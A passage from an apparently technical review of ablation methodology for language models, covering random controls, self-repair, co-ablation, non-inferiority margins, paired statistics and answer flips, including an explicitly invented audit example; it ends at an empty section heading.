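If refusals fall after a researcher removes a component, the intact model's refusals depended on that component in some way, but the component may not be where the model stores its tendency to refuse. To refuse, a model has to understand the request, recognise the harm, follow its instructions and begin its reply with suitable words, and damage to any of these steps can reduce refusals. Hong and colleagues traced the 3-bit model's toxicity to a general failure to follow instructions. The model ignored both the system prompt's ban on toxic content and the required answer format on an unrelated test.

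Quantization changes weights throughout a model, so it reveals even less about location. But it can show whether the pattern of the change matters or only its size. Kaya made six random changes to the weights of Llama-3.2-3B, each as large as the 4-bit rounding error. These lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 1.1 points on average, while the real rounding error lowered it by 10.3. The pattern of the rounding error therefore mattered, but the experiment could not trace its effect to any layer.

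Measurements inside the model don't reliably show whether it still refuses, either. Earlier research linked refusal in chat models to a single direction in the residual stream. Kadadekar found that this direction was almost unchanged in every quantized model tested for it (cosine similarity above 0.97), including models that had lost most of their refusals. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this did not distinguish the dangerous versions from the rest. Kaya found that activations had shifted along the refusal direction in some versions whose behaviour had not changed.

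The case that a component is linked to refusal would be stronger if ablating it made the model answer more of the harmful requests, coherently and usefully, while barely changing how it handles harmless requests that resemble them, how well it performs in the same subjects and how well it follows other instructions.

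## Telling a specific loss from general damage and from compensation

A score can fall after an ablation because the removal made the model worse at everything, and it can hold steady because other parts made up for the loss. To rule out these explanations, a researcher has to compare the ablation with others, test the model on other tasks, and sometimes remove several parts together.

### Random removals of the same size

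Suppose a researcher removes 20 attention heads and accuracy on addition falls from 80 to 40 percent. If removing 20 other heads at random lowers it to 45 percent, nearly all of the loss comes from taking out any 20 heads. A random removal of the same number and kind of parts is called a matched random control. Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses one to score circuits, which are sets of parts that together produce a behaviour:

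necessity = (accuracy without the control parts − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

In the example, necessity is (45 − 40)/80, or about 0.06. If the random removal had left accuracy at 76 percent, necessity would be 0.45.

The randomly chosen components must match the circuit's components in kind, because ablating some kinds does more damage than ablating others. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up only about 4 percent of the components, so an unrestricted random draw would consist almost entirely of single attention heads. Ablating those would be too mild a comparison for a circuit with many MLP blocks.

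An experiment with a hybrid model shows that position matters too. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Qwen3.5-0.8B. Six of its 24 layers use ordinary attention, which gives each token access to every earlier one. The other 18 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The researchers removed all the layers of one kind, then removed the same number of layers at random. Accuracy in the table is the average over five benchmarks.

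| Layers removed | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 7.6 |
| All 18 linear-attention layers | 20.2% | 268,337 |
| 18 random layers | 19.9% | 1,748,920 |
| All 6 ordinary attention layers | 21.0% | 625 |
| 6 random layers | 20.6% | 41,154 |

The accuracy figures can't show whether the kind of layer matters. Four of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model that scored about 25 percent on those by guessing and solved no mathematics problems would average 20 percent. All four damaged models are already at that level, where further damage wouldn't lower their scores.

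Perplexity can show a difference, and by that measure the six random layers seem to matter 66 times as much as the six attention layers. But the perplexity for random layers is an average of five draws, one of which included the first layer and gave 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so removing the attention layers did more damage than most of the random removals. Averaging the five losses instead of the five perplexities would shrink the 66-fold gap to at most twofold. Borobia and colleagues note the high variance and urge caution.

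The first layer uses linear attention, so the targeted removal could never have included it. A fairer control would draw layers from similar depths. Reporting every draw and where the targeted removal ranks among them would also help. Five draws are too few, since a removal no different from the random ones would still rank worst of the six about one time in six.

### Tasks that should survive

A random control can't show that the chosen parts serve one task in particular, so the researcher also has to test the model on tasks that the removal shouldn't affect.

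An ablation can lower accuracy more on one task than on another just because the first task is harder. If it lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99 to 95 percent, accuracy falls by 4 points on a one-step task but by about 30 points on a ten-step task. The larger drop can look like the loss of something specific to the longer task, even though the ablation did the same damage to every step.

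Researchers who study brain injury face the same problem, and they look for a double dissociation. Some patients speak haltingly after an injury but understand much of what they hear. Others, with injuries elsewhere, speak fluently but understand little. The first group alone could be explained by speaking being harder than understanding and so failing first, but no single ranking of difficulty can explain both groups.

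For a model, the pattern requires two removals and two tasks. Removing A has to harm task 1 but not task 2, and removing B has to do the reverse. The experiment on grammar neurons described earlier, which used a control with matching perplexity, came close to this pattern.

A double dissociation still covers only the tasks tested. Part A may also serve a third task, and the two tasks may share many parts besides A and B.

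### Swapping circuits between tasks

Li and Subramani made this kind of comparison across five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name-choosing task IOI, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of a school science exam.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's parts by importance. They used two ranking methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching), which use gradients to estimate what would happen if each part received its value from a slightly altered prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10 percent for at least half the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

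Their measure of specificity compares what a task loses without its own circuit with what it loses without the circuits of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

This holds the task fixed, so a task's difficulty can't create a gap. A circuit could still create one if removing it did unusual damage to every task, but that would also lower the other tasks' gaps. If every drop were just the difficulty of the task plus the severity of the removal, the average gap over all six tasks would be exactly zero. An average gap well above zero therefore points to the same thing as a double dissociation.

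Every experiment was run twice, once with whole heads and MLP blocks and once with single neurons. In the table, reuse is the share of one example's list that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| Circuit made of | Ranking method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (average) | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
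| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The same whole heads and MLP blocks recurred from example to example, and removing them did more damage than removing the controls, so these circuits were good by the usual standards. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their tasks, though they covered only a small part of what mattered for any one example.

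The average gap of 5.4 points under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps above 13 points. The gaps for the other three models were between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Addition was also an exception. Removing only the heads and blocks that were in addition's circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

#### Two weaknesses in the large circuits

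The 0.7-point gap may understate how specific the parts are. Under EAP-IG, the circuits contained most of each model's MLP blocks. A typical addition circuit included all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks is unlikely to do any task, and if both removals reduce accuracy to its minimum, the gap has to be small.

The size of these circuits also undermines the random control. If a circuit contains every MLP block, none are left outside it for a matching control. The control then has to be a milder ablation, so the measured necessity is probably too high. The same problem arises in any ablation that removes most of the parts of one kind.

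Neither weakness applies to the neuron circuits, which take up a far smaller fraction of the model. Their gaps of 27 points or more are good evidence that some parts serve one task more than others.

#### What the shared parts do

One explanation for the overlap is that the tasks depend on the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whatever words the task required. Removing such components would harm addition even though they aren't specific to it.

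The ranking method is another source of doubt, because it affected a circuit's membership more than the task did. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

A task's circuit can miss the parts that choose the answer. In most cases, removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated a similar result in Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoder features. The model still answered every example correctly after they removed the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples, but removing each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ from sentence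 to sentence. Testing only the recurring features might have led someone to conclude that IOI doesn't depend on sparse autoencoder features at all.

### Two parts that can each do the job

The opposite mistake is to treat a part as unused because removing it changes nothing. Suppose a model answers correctly when its margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is positive. Parts A and B can each add 4 to the margin, and the rest of the model subtracts 1.

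| | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both always write | 7 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| B writes only when A has not | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The model answers correctly until both parts, A and B, are removed, so accuracy is the same in both cases. If both parts always write, the model is redundant, and removing one lowers the margin. If B writes only when A is absent, the model repairs itself, and removing A leaves even the margin unchanged.

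This kind of self-repair happens within a single forward pass, without changing the weights, unlike the recovery that engineers get by finetuning a pruned model. Researchers measure it by comparing a part's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the part's own output adds to a logit, with every later part held at its original output. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the part is ablated and the later parts are free to respond.

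McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the total and direct effects of ablating layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because a removal might also break later layers.

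"The Hydra Effect" gives an example in which removing the attention block of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 contribute much more. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP blocks also compensated. They normally reduce the logit of the model's top token, and they reduced it less when layers promoting that token were removed. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

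Some researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate for lost parts from dropout, a training method that switches off parts at random. The DeepMind model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break parts by accident and so reward a model that can compensate, but they call this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect with single heads and ordinary text. They define it as

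self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the actual change minus the expected change, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In experiments, self-repair appeared in several families of models, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

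Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains contributes more to the logits. If the right token's logit is 10 and this scales it up by 2 percent, the logit gains 0.2 without any change in the other components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 percent of the repair. The effect is also stronger under zero ablation than under gentler replacements.

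### Spare parts or released brakes

The effect called "self-repair" can come from a spare part that switches on when the main one fails, as the name suggests, or from a part that was working against the main one all along. Suppose one part adds 1 to a logit, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first part removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference looks like repair, but it arises because the later part has stopped subtracting.

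Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is what self-repair generally is. Their dose scale, described earlier, lets them weaken a signal gradually instead of deleting it. A spare that waits for a failure should do nothing at first and then start up at some point. A part that opposes the signal should ease off in proportion as the signal weakens, which gives a straight line:

contribution at dose λ = baseline + γλ

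A negative γ means the part opposes the signal. In four models classifying statements as true or false, 68 of the 81 neurons and directions tested had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others to within about 9 percent of the range. All seven heads in GPT-2 small that followed the rule on IOI also opposed the signal.

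The results are good evidence against a sudden switch in the parts tested, though a gentle curve might have fitted as well as a line. But the parts were chosen partly because they write words related to truth and falsehood, so the results can't show how common opponents are in general. They also cover only single-token answers.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* separates the possible sources of repair by bookkeeping. For IOI, it divides the damage as follows:

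harm to the margin = contribution removed − released opposition − extra help from other parts − rescaling

Setting the ten most useful heads of GPT-2 XL to zero led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released opposition supplied 0.32 of this, extra help from other heads and MLP blocks 0.51, and rescaling 0.14. So opposition explains only part of the repair in that model. But the figure for extra help includes every component whose contribution rose, even those that might be opponents on Ahmad and colleagues' measure.

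The balance changed with size. The table compares the smallest and largest Pythia models tested, after removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits in each.

| | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Pythia, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.55 logits | 0.12 logits |
| Harm left in the margin | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Opposition in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The small model slightly overcorrected, while about three quarters of the damage remained in the large one. One reason is that the small model had more opposition to release. A finding that a small model works without certain heads may therefore not hold in a larger model of the same family. For IOI at least, removing heads also measures their contribution more accurately in the larger model. Because the heads' outputs were set to zero, some of the harm at 12 billion parameters could be spoofing, which would look like weaker repair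 under this method.

### Removing parts together

Whatever causes the repair, researchers can counter it by removing the likely substitutes as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does this for IOI in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified three main heads that copy the right name and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowers the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

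A further test shows that the backups' response matters. The researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could not respond. The margin fell by another 0.57.

The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an idle part in every test on the intact model that looks at parts one at a time. Both contribute nothing, and removing either changes nothing. The difference appears only after something else has gone, so the method scores each part by how much its importance grows:

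growth = effect of removing the part once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

When a known backup is paired at random with another head, this score ranks the backup higher 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary single ablation. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they ran the method with these trios removed instead, the figure was 40 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. This control is stricter than matching only the number of heads removed, because it rules out the possibility that any equally harmful removal would have exposed the backups.

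The method worked less well on other behaviours. Its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average agreement between the two rankings was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. It also needs a researcher to specify the main parts, so it won't find a pair of substitutes that nobody suspects.

#### Why nobody tries every combination

A complete answer would require testing every combination of parts, and the number of combinations grows too fast for that. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. A model with 32 layers has about 10.5 million sets of eight layers and 4.3 billion sets of any size. Testing all 4.3 billion at one second each would take 136 years.

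Pruning researchers often settle for sequential ablation. They delete the part whose removal does the least harm, test the remaining parts again, and repeat. Each test runs on the damaged model, so a backup's importance becomes measurable once the part it backs up is gone. The method can still miss the best set of parts to delete because it never reconsiders a deletion.

In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026), deleting layer 27 alone raised perplexity least, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. Sequential deletion chose layers 27 and 10, with a perplexity of 15.45, but the best pair was 10 and 11, at 15.43. Interactions between layers can therefore change which pair is best to delete, though the difference here was only 0.02.

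#### Sharing out the credit

Ding and colleagues treat the layers as players in a game whose prize is the model's performance. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide such a prize, is the average amount a player adds when the players join in a random order. In a model where either A or B is enough, whichever joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing. Each joins first half the time, so each gets half the credit.

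| | Loss without A alone | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both parts are needed | 1 | 1 | ½ |

This corrects an error in single ablation, which would give no credit to either of two interchangeable parts. But the values are the same when both parts are needed, so an engineer can't use them to determine whether deleting one part is safe.

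Computing an exact Shapley value requires testing every combination of layers, so Ding and colleagues estimate it. They measure perplexity for a sample of models with different layers missing and train a small network to predict perplexity for other combinations. They then compute Shapley values from the network's predictions and delete the layers with the lowest values.

This last step can go wrong even if every value is exact. Suppose layers A and B are interchangeable and together add 1 to the model's score, while C adds 0.6 by itself. A and B each have a value of 0.5, so deleting the two layers with the lowest values removes both and lowers the score by 1. Deleting A and C would lower it by only 0.6. Sequential ablation would find that pair, because once A is deleted, deleting B would lower the score by more than deleting C.

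The results were also mixed. After removing 12 layers from LLaMA-2-7B, Ding and colleagues' method gave a perplexity of 38.1 on Wikipedia text, compared with 58.1 for a sequential method called SLEB. On Llama 3 8B, SLEB did much better on the same text (126.9 against 304.5), though Ding and colleagues' method did better on two other text collections.

### Should a repaired part count as important?

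Rushing and Nanda ask whether a part with a large direct effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if the model recovers completely from losing it. McGrath and colleagues raise the related question of whether to attribute an answer to the original layer or to the parts that would have compensated for its loss.

If the model keeps a behaviour without a part, that part is not important to someone who wants to delete it. How the model compensates makes no difference as long as the substitutes stay in place. But the test result can't be relied on after another deletion. If an engineer removes a head one month and its backup the next, relying each time on an earlier test of the intact model, the model can lose the behaviour even though it kept it when each head was removed alone.

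The part is important to someone who wants to explain how the intact model reaches its answer. In GPT-2 small, the three main heads write much of the signal that favours the right name, even though backups exist. An explanation that left out those heads would describe a damaged model instead of the one people use. For this purpose, the direct effect is better evidence than the total effect, provided that the researcher also checks whether other parts normally cancel some of it.

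Substitutes matter most to someone who wants to stop a model from doing something. Removing the main parts may barely weaken the behaviour because other parts take over, and this can't be seen by testing which parts matter in the intact model. The person has to test the model after the removal, keep removing parts until the behaviour stops, and compare the result with random removals to check that the cause wasn't general damage.

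Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that repair is usually incomplete. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so even a weakened effect is often enough to identify them. The parts most likely to be misjudged are those of borderline importance and those whose substitutes happen to compensate fully on the task being tested.

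## How much evidence a finding of no loss needs

A test can also miss a loss because it has too few questions. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before an ablation and 68 after it. The usual statistical test will find no significant difference, because a gap this small could easily arise by chance if the ablation did nothing. But it could also arise if the ablation had lowered the model's true accuracy by 6 points.

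Medical statisticians are familiar with the mistake of treating a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) considered misreading non-significant findings a far greater problem than overrating significant ones. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues reviewed 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim rested on a test that had only failed to find a difference.

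### The largest acceptable loss

Drug researchers avoid the mistake by choosing a non-inferiority margin before the trial. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* defines it as the largest loss of benefit that would still be acceptable in a new treatment. The European Medicines Agency recommends writing the margin into the trial's protocol and then calculating a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The new treatment passes only if the whole interval is on the right side of the margin. For an ablation, the condition is

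lower end of the interval for (ablated score − intact score) > −margin

A small test can no longer help the researcher's case, because it gives a wide interval, which is likely to cross the margin.

The margin should depend on how much there is to lose. In drug trials, researchers often estimate how much better the existing drug is than a placebo and require the new one to keep at least half of that benefit. For a multiple-choice exam, random guessing can serve as the placebo. If the intact model scores 31 percent on a four-option exam, it is only 6 points above guessing, and a 3-point margin would let the ablated model lose half of that advantage. If the intact model scores 27 percent, a model that guesses at random could meet the same margin.

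A test that can't detect a real difference can't support a finding of no loss, as *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out for medical trials. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, checked for this problem by including two model versions already known to be worse, and the test detected both. An ablation researcher can do the same with a model with too many layers removed.

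Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose, since a researcher can always find one wide enough to support a finding of no loss. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results had been inspected. It labelled the analysis exploratory, which is the honest way to report a margin chosen this late.

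### Comparing the same questions

Suppose an ablated model and the intact one answer the same 1,000 questions. The ablation turns 60 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 2 points. If b is the number of answers lost, c the number gained and N the number of questions, then

change = (c − b) / N

standard error = √[ (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ] / √N

The standard error is √(0.1 − 0.0004)/√1,000, or about 1.0 point. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about −4.0 to 0.0 points. A loss of 4 points is still plausible, so the model does not meet a 3-point margin.

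With 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval runs from about −8 to +4, so the ablation could have seriously damaged the model or improved it.

In the larger test, whether the drop is significant depends on the choice of statistical test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact test that looks only for losses. Here it gives a p-value of 0.028, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The two-sided version, which looks for a change in either direction, gives 0.057. The result fails the 3-point margin whichever test is used.

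The calculation is paired, meaning it compares the two models question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended pairing for language models because most questions are easy or hard for both versions, and those questions add no noise to the difference. Treating scores of 70 and 68 percent as coming from separate sets of questions would make the interval about twice as wide, from −6.1 to +2.1.

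#### How many questions are enough

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, turned the paired calculation into a planning rule. If a share p of the answers changes between right and wrong, and the margin is m, the number of questions needed is

N = 6.18 × p / m²

Singh estimated p from 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. For MMLU, where 14 percent of answers typically changed, a 2-point margin needs 2,164 questions and a 1-point margin needs 8,656. GPQA, a harder science exam, needs only 749 for a 2-point margin because fewer of its answers changed, so an exam's difficulty is a poor guide to how many questions it needs.

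These numbers are minimums because they use a 90 percent interval and assume that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 2 points and the margin is 3, the test has to resolve the remaining 1 point, which takes about 6,200 questions when a tenth of the answers change. The formula gives an 80 percent chance of success only for the one-sided claim that the score has not fallen by more than the margin. Singh applies it to the two-sided claim that the score has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin, for which the chance is about 60 percent. Reaching 80 percent for that claim would take about 3,000 MMLU questions instead of 2,164.

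### Changed answers behind a steady score

In the example with 1,000 questions, a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong, although accuracy moved by only 2 points. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called such changes flips. They compared six quantization methods and found accuracy within 2 points of the original, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. When they deleted the last layers of Llama 2 13B one after another, its MMLU accuracy changed only modestly, but the number of flips rose almost linearly.

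Damage to a model can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model's wrong answers usually lead the alternatives by a smaller margin than its right answers do, so they change more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2 percent of the wrong MMLU answers changed, compared with 5.0 percent of the right ones. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 questions right. If 6 percent of the right answers change, it loses 30 correct answers. If 15 percent of the wrong ones change and two in five of those become right, it gains 30, and its accuracy stays the same.

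Such cancellation is common. In Singh's collection, 145 comparisons had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, and in 128 of them some answers had flipped. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that accuracy alone can't guarantee that a model still gets the same questions right. If accuracy goes from 70 to 68 percent, anywhere from 2 to 62 percent of the answers could have flipped.

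A model's answers can flip without any damage to the model. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B with the same command, and 1.3 percent of its answers flipped because of rounding differences in the hardware. Changing the software or the graphics processors raised the figure to as much as 2.8 percent. Random sampling adds more flips. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's word choices vary, Kaplan found that an unmodified model gave inconsistent answers to 9 of 40 hard problems.

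The number of flips also doesn't show how many were gains and how many were losses. Kübler and colleagues compared two compressed versions of the same Llama model with similar flip rates, 8.7 and 9.0 percent. Accuracy was almost unchanged in one and fell by 0.79 points in the other, a loss too large to attribute to chance. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) therefore counts gains and losses separately. A researcher who does this and also reruns the intact model can distinguish ordinary variation from a change caused by the ablation.

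If an ablation makes a model lose 40 correct answers and gain 40 others, the model still scores as well as before. But the gains don't offset the losses if the claim is that users can switch to the ablated model without noticing, because someone who relied on a lost answer isn't helped by a correct answer to a different question.

### Many tests and one average

With 20 independent tests and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, an ablation that does nothing has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. Researchers usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares English and other languages in 40 combinations of task and compressed model. In one, accuracy fell 1.1 points more in the other languages than in English, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.1. After the correction, the p-value was 0.78.

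That p-value isn't evidence that performance fell equally across the languages. Correcting for many tests makes false alarms rarer but real losses harder to detect, so a damaged model can look intact to anyone who reads "not significant" as "no loss".

A claim that the model meets every margin needs no correction for multiple tests, because a model that truly exceeds one margin has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing that test, and so of passing them all. However, a harmless ablation may fail by chance. With ten independent tests and an 80 percent chance of passing each, it passes all ten only 11 percent of the time. If the researcher instead claims no loss only on the tests the model passed, each test adds another chance of a false pass, so the intervals should be wider. For this reason, *PRISM* uses 98 percent intervals for its five equivalence claims.

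Averaging the tests avoids the problem of many results, but it can hide a collapse on one of them. If nine benchmarks don't change and the tenth falls from 60 to 30 percent, the average falls by 3 points. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it open questions in several languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

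Kübler and colleagues offer a test for this situation. It checks whether the clearest drop on any benchmark is larger than chance would explain, given the number of benchmarks. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, this test gave a p-value of 0.014, while pooling all the questions gave 0.21, which alone would have raised no concern.

#### Repeated tries and reworded questions

Most benchmarks run each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 simple tasks, each in four closely related versions, and ran every version six times. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, but they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to get all four versions of a task right on four tries each.

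Small differences on single tries became much larger when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind under this rule. Kelly and colleagues did not test ablated models, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If an ablation lowers the chance of a right answer from 99 to 97 percent and the tries are independent, the chance of 16 right answers falls from 85 to 61 percent. A 3-point margin on single tries may therefore be far too wide for a model that has to work every time.

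Extra versions of a question and repeated tries at it don't count as independent questions. In the 12 best models, results on versions of the same task had a correlation between 0.09 and 0.20, so for estimating one model's accuracy, the 544 prompts give only about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it calculates an interval. Averaging repeated tries still helps, because it removes some of the randomness in a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller.

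### An invented audit

In this invented example, a researcher deletes layers 21 to 24 from a 32-layer model with 8 billion parameters, does not retrain it, and calls the four layers redundant. An auditor sets a margin for each test, runs the original and the cut model on the same material, and gets these results. Changes are in percentage points except where the table gives nats.

| Test | Size | Lost | Gained | Change (95% interval) | Largest loss allowed | Margin |
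|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 1 million tokens | – | – | +0.040 nats (0.037 to 0.043) | 0.050 nats | Met |
| Exam, likelihood scoring | 2,000 questions | 90 | 80 | −0.5 (−1.8 to +0.8) | 3 | Met |
| Word problems, written answers | 1,000 problems | 130 | 50 | −8.0 (−10.6 to −5.4) | 3 | Exceeded |
| Short programs | 400 tasks | 24 | 20 | −1.0 (−4.2 to +2.2) | 3 | Undecided |
| Well-known facts, written answers | 2,000 questions | 70 | 60 | −0.5 (−1.6 to +0.6) | 3 | Met |
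| Rare facts, written answers | 1,500 questions | 100 | 25 | −5.0 (−6.4 to −3.6) | 3 | Exceeded |
| Refusing harmful requests | 1,000 requests | 12 | 8 | −0.4 (−1.3 to +0.5) | 2 | Met |
| Answering harmless lookalikes | 500 requests | 14 | 16 | +0.4 (−1.7 to +2.5) | 3 | Met |

As a control, the auditor deletes 20 random sets of four layers from the same part of the model. These deletions raise loss on the web text by 0.09 to 1.40 nats, so deleting the chosen layers does less damage than deleting any of the random sets.

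The word problems alone are enough to reject the label "redundant". The 1-point drop on programs isn't significant, but that doesn't show the ablation is harmless, because the interval includes losses of more than 4 points. If the true loss is 1 point, the auditor would need about 2,200 programs for an 80 percent chance of showing that the loss is within the margin.

The auditor wants to claim the five tests that the model passed, out of eight. Allowing for eight opportunities means widening each interval from 1.96 to about 2.73 standard errors, and all five still pass. The strongest sentence that the results permit is then:

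On these tests, deleting layers 21 to 24 without retraining raised the model's loss by less than 0.05 nats. Scores fell by less than 3 points on the exam, on well-known facts and on answering harmless requests, and by less than 2 points on refusing harmful requests. However, they fell by about 8 points on written word problems and about 5 points on rare facts.

The auditor can add that these layers mattered less for predicting web text than 20 random sets did, and that it is unknown how ablating them affects programming.

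Leaving out a test changes what the auditor can claim in the sentence. Without the word problems, the sentence would lose its most damaging clause and sound better, so the auditor would have to state that nobody had tested written reasoning. Without the rare facts, the auditor would still have to write "well-known facts", although many writers would shorten it to "facts". Without the harmless lookalikes, the auditor could still report the refusal result but couldn't rule out that the model was refusing everything. Without the random removals, the auditor would lose only the comparison with other layers.

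### Which tests to run first

One clear failure is enough to reject a claim that layers are redundant, so it makes sense to start with tests that are quick or that the model is likely to fail. Measuring loss on ordinary text takes minutes and eliminates the worst candidates. Written word problems should come next, because they often reveal damage that multiple-choice exams miss. In the invented audit, 300 problems with the same proportions would have given an interval of −12.7 to −3.3, already beyond the margin, so the auditor could have stopped there.

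A researcher who checks the results after every 50 problems and stops at the first favourable interval will pass too many damaged models. Anyone who may stop early should fix the number of checks, and the evidence required at each, before the first check.

A quick screen is enough for choosing which of 100 possible deletions to study further, or for a claim only about loss, but not for a claim about abilities. Kaplan measured how closely a 3-bit model's next-token probabilities matched the original's, and compared this with how much worse a judge rated its answers. Across 220 responses, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.19 for a Qwen model and 0.25 for a Llama model. The probabilities matched less closely on English prose than on hard mathematics and programming problems, yet the Qwen model's ratings fell less on prose (0.46 points on a seven-point scale) than on the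 hard problems (1.11 points).

Researchers who compare many ablations of one model can also use fewer questions by dropping those whose answers never change. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers. The model was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Dropping these questions cut the test almost in half but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that a 4-bit version produced.

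This shortcut is riskier for ablations than for rounding. Mild randomness identifies the questions on which the model is uncertain, but deleting a layer might destroy an ability in which the model was completely confident. Such a loss would show up on the questions that the model always got right, so a researcher should keep a random sample of them. The researcher should also remember that a drop of 3 points on the shortened exam corresponds to a smaller drop on the full one.

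### What to report

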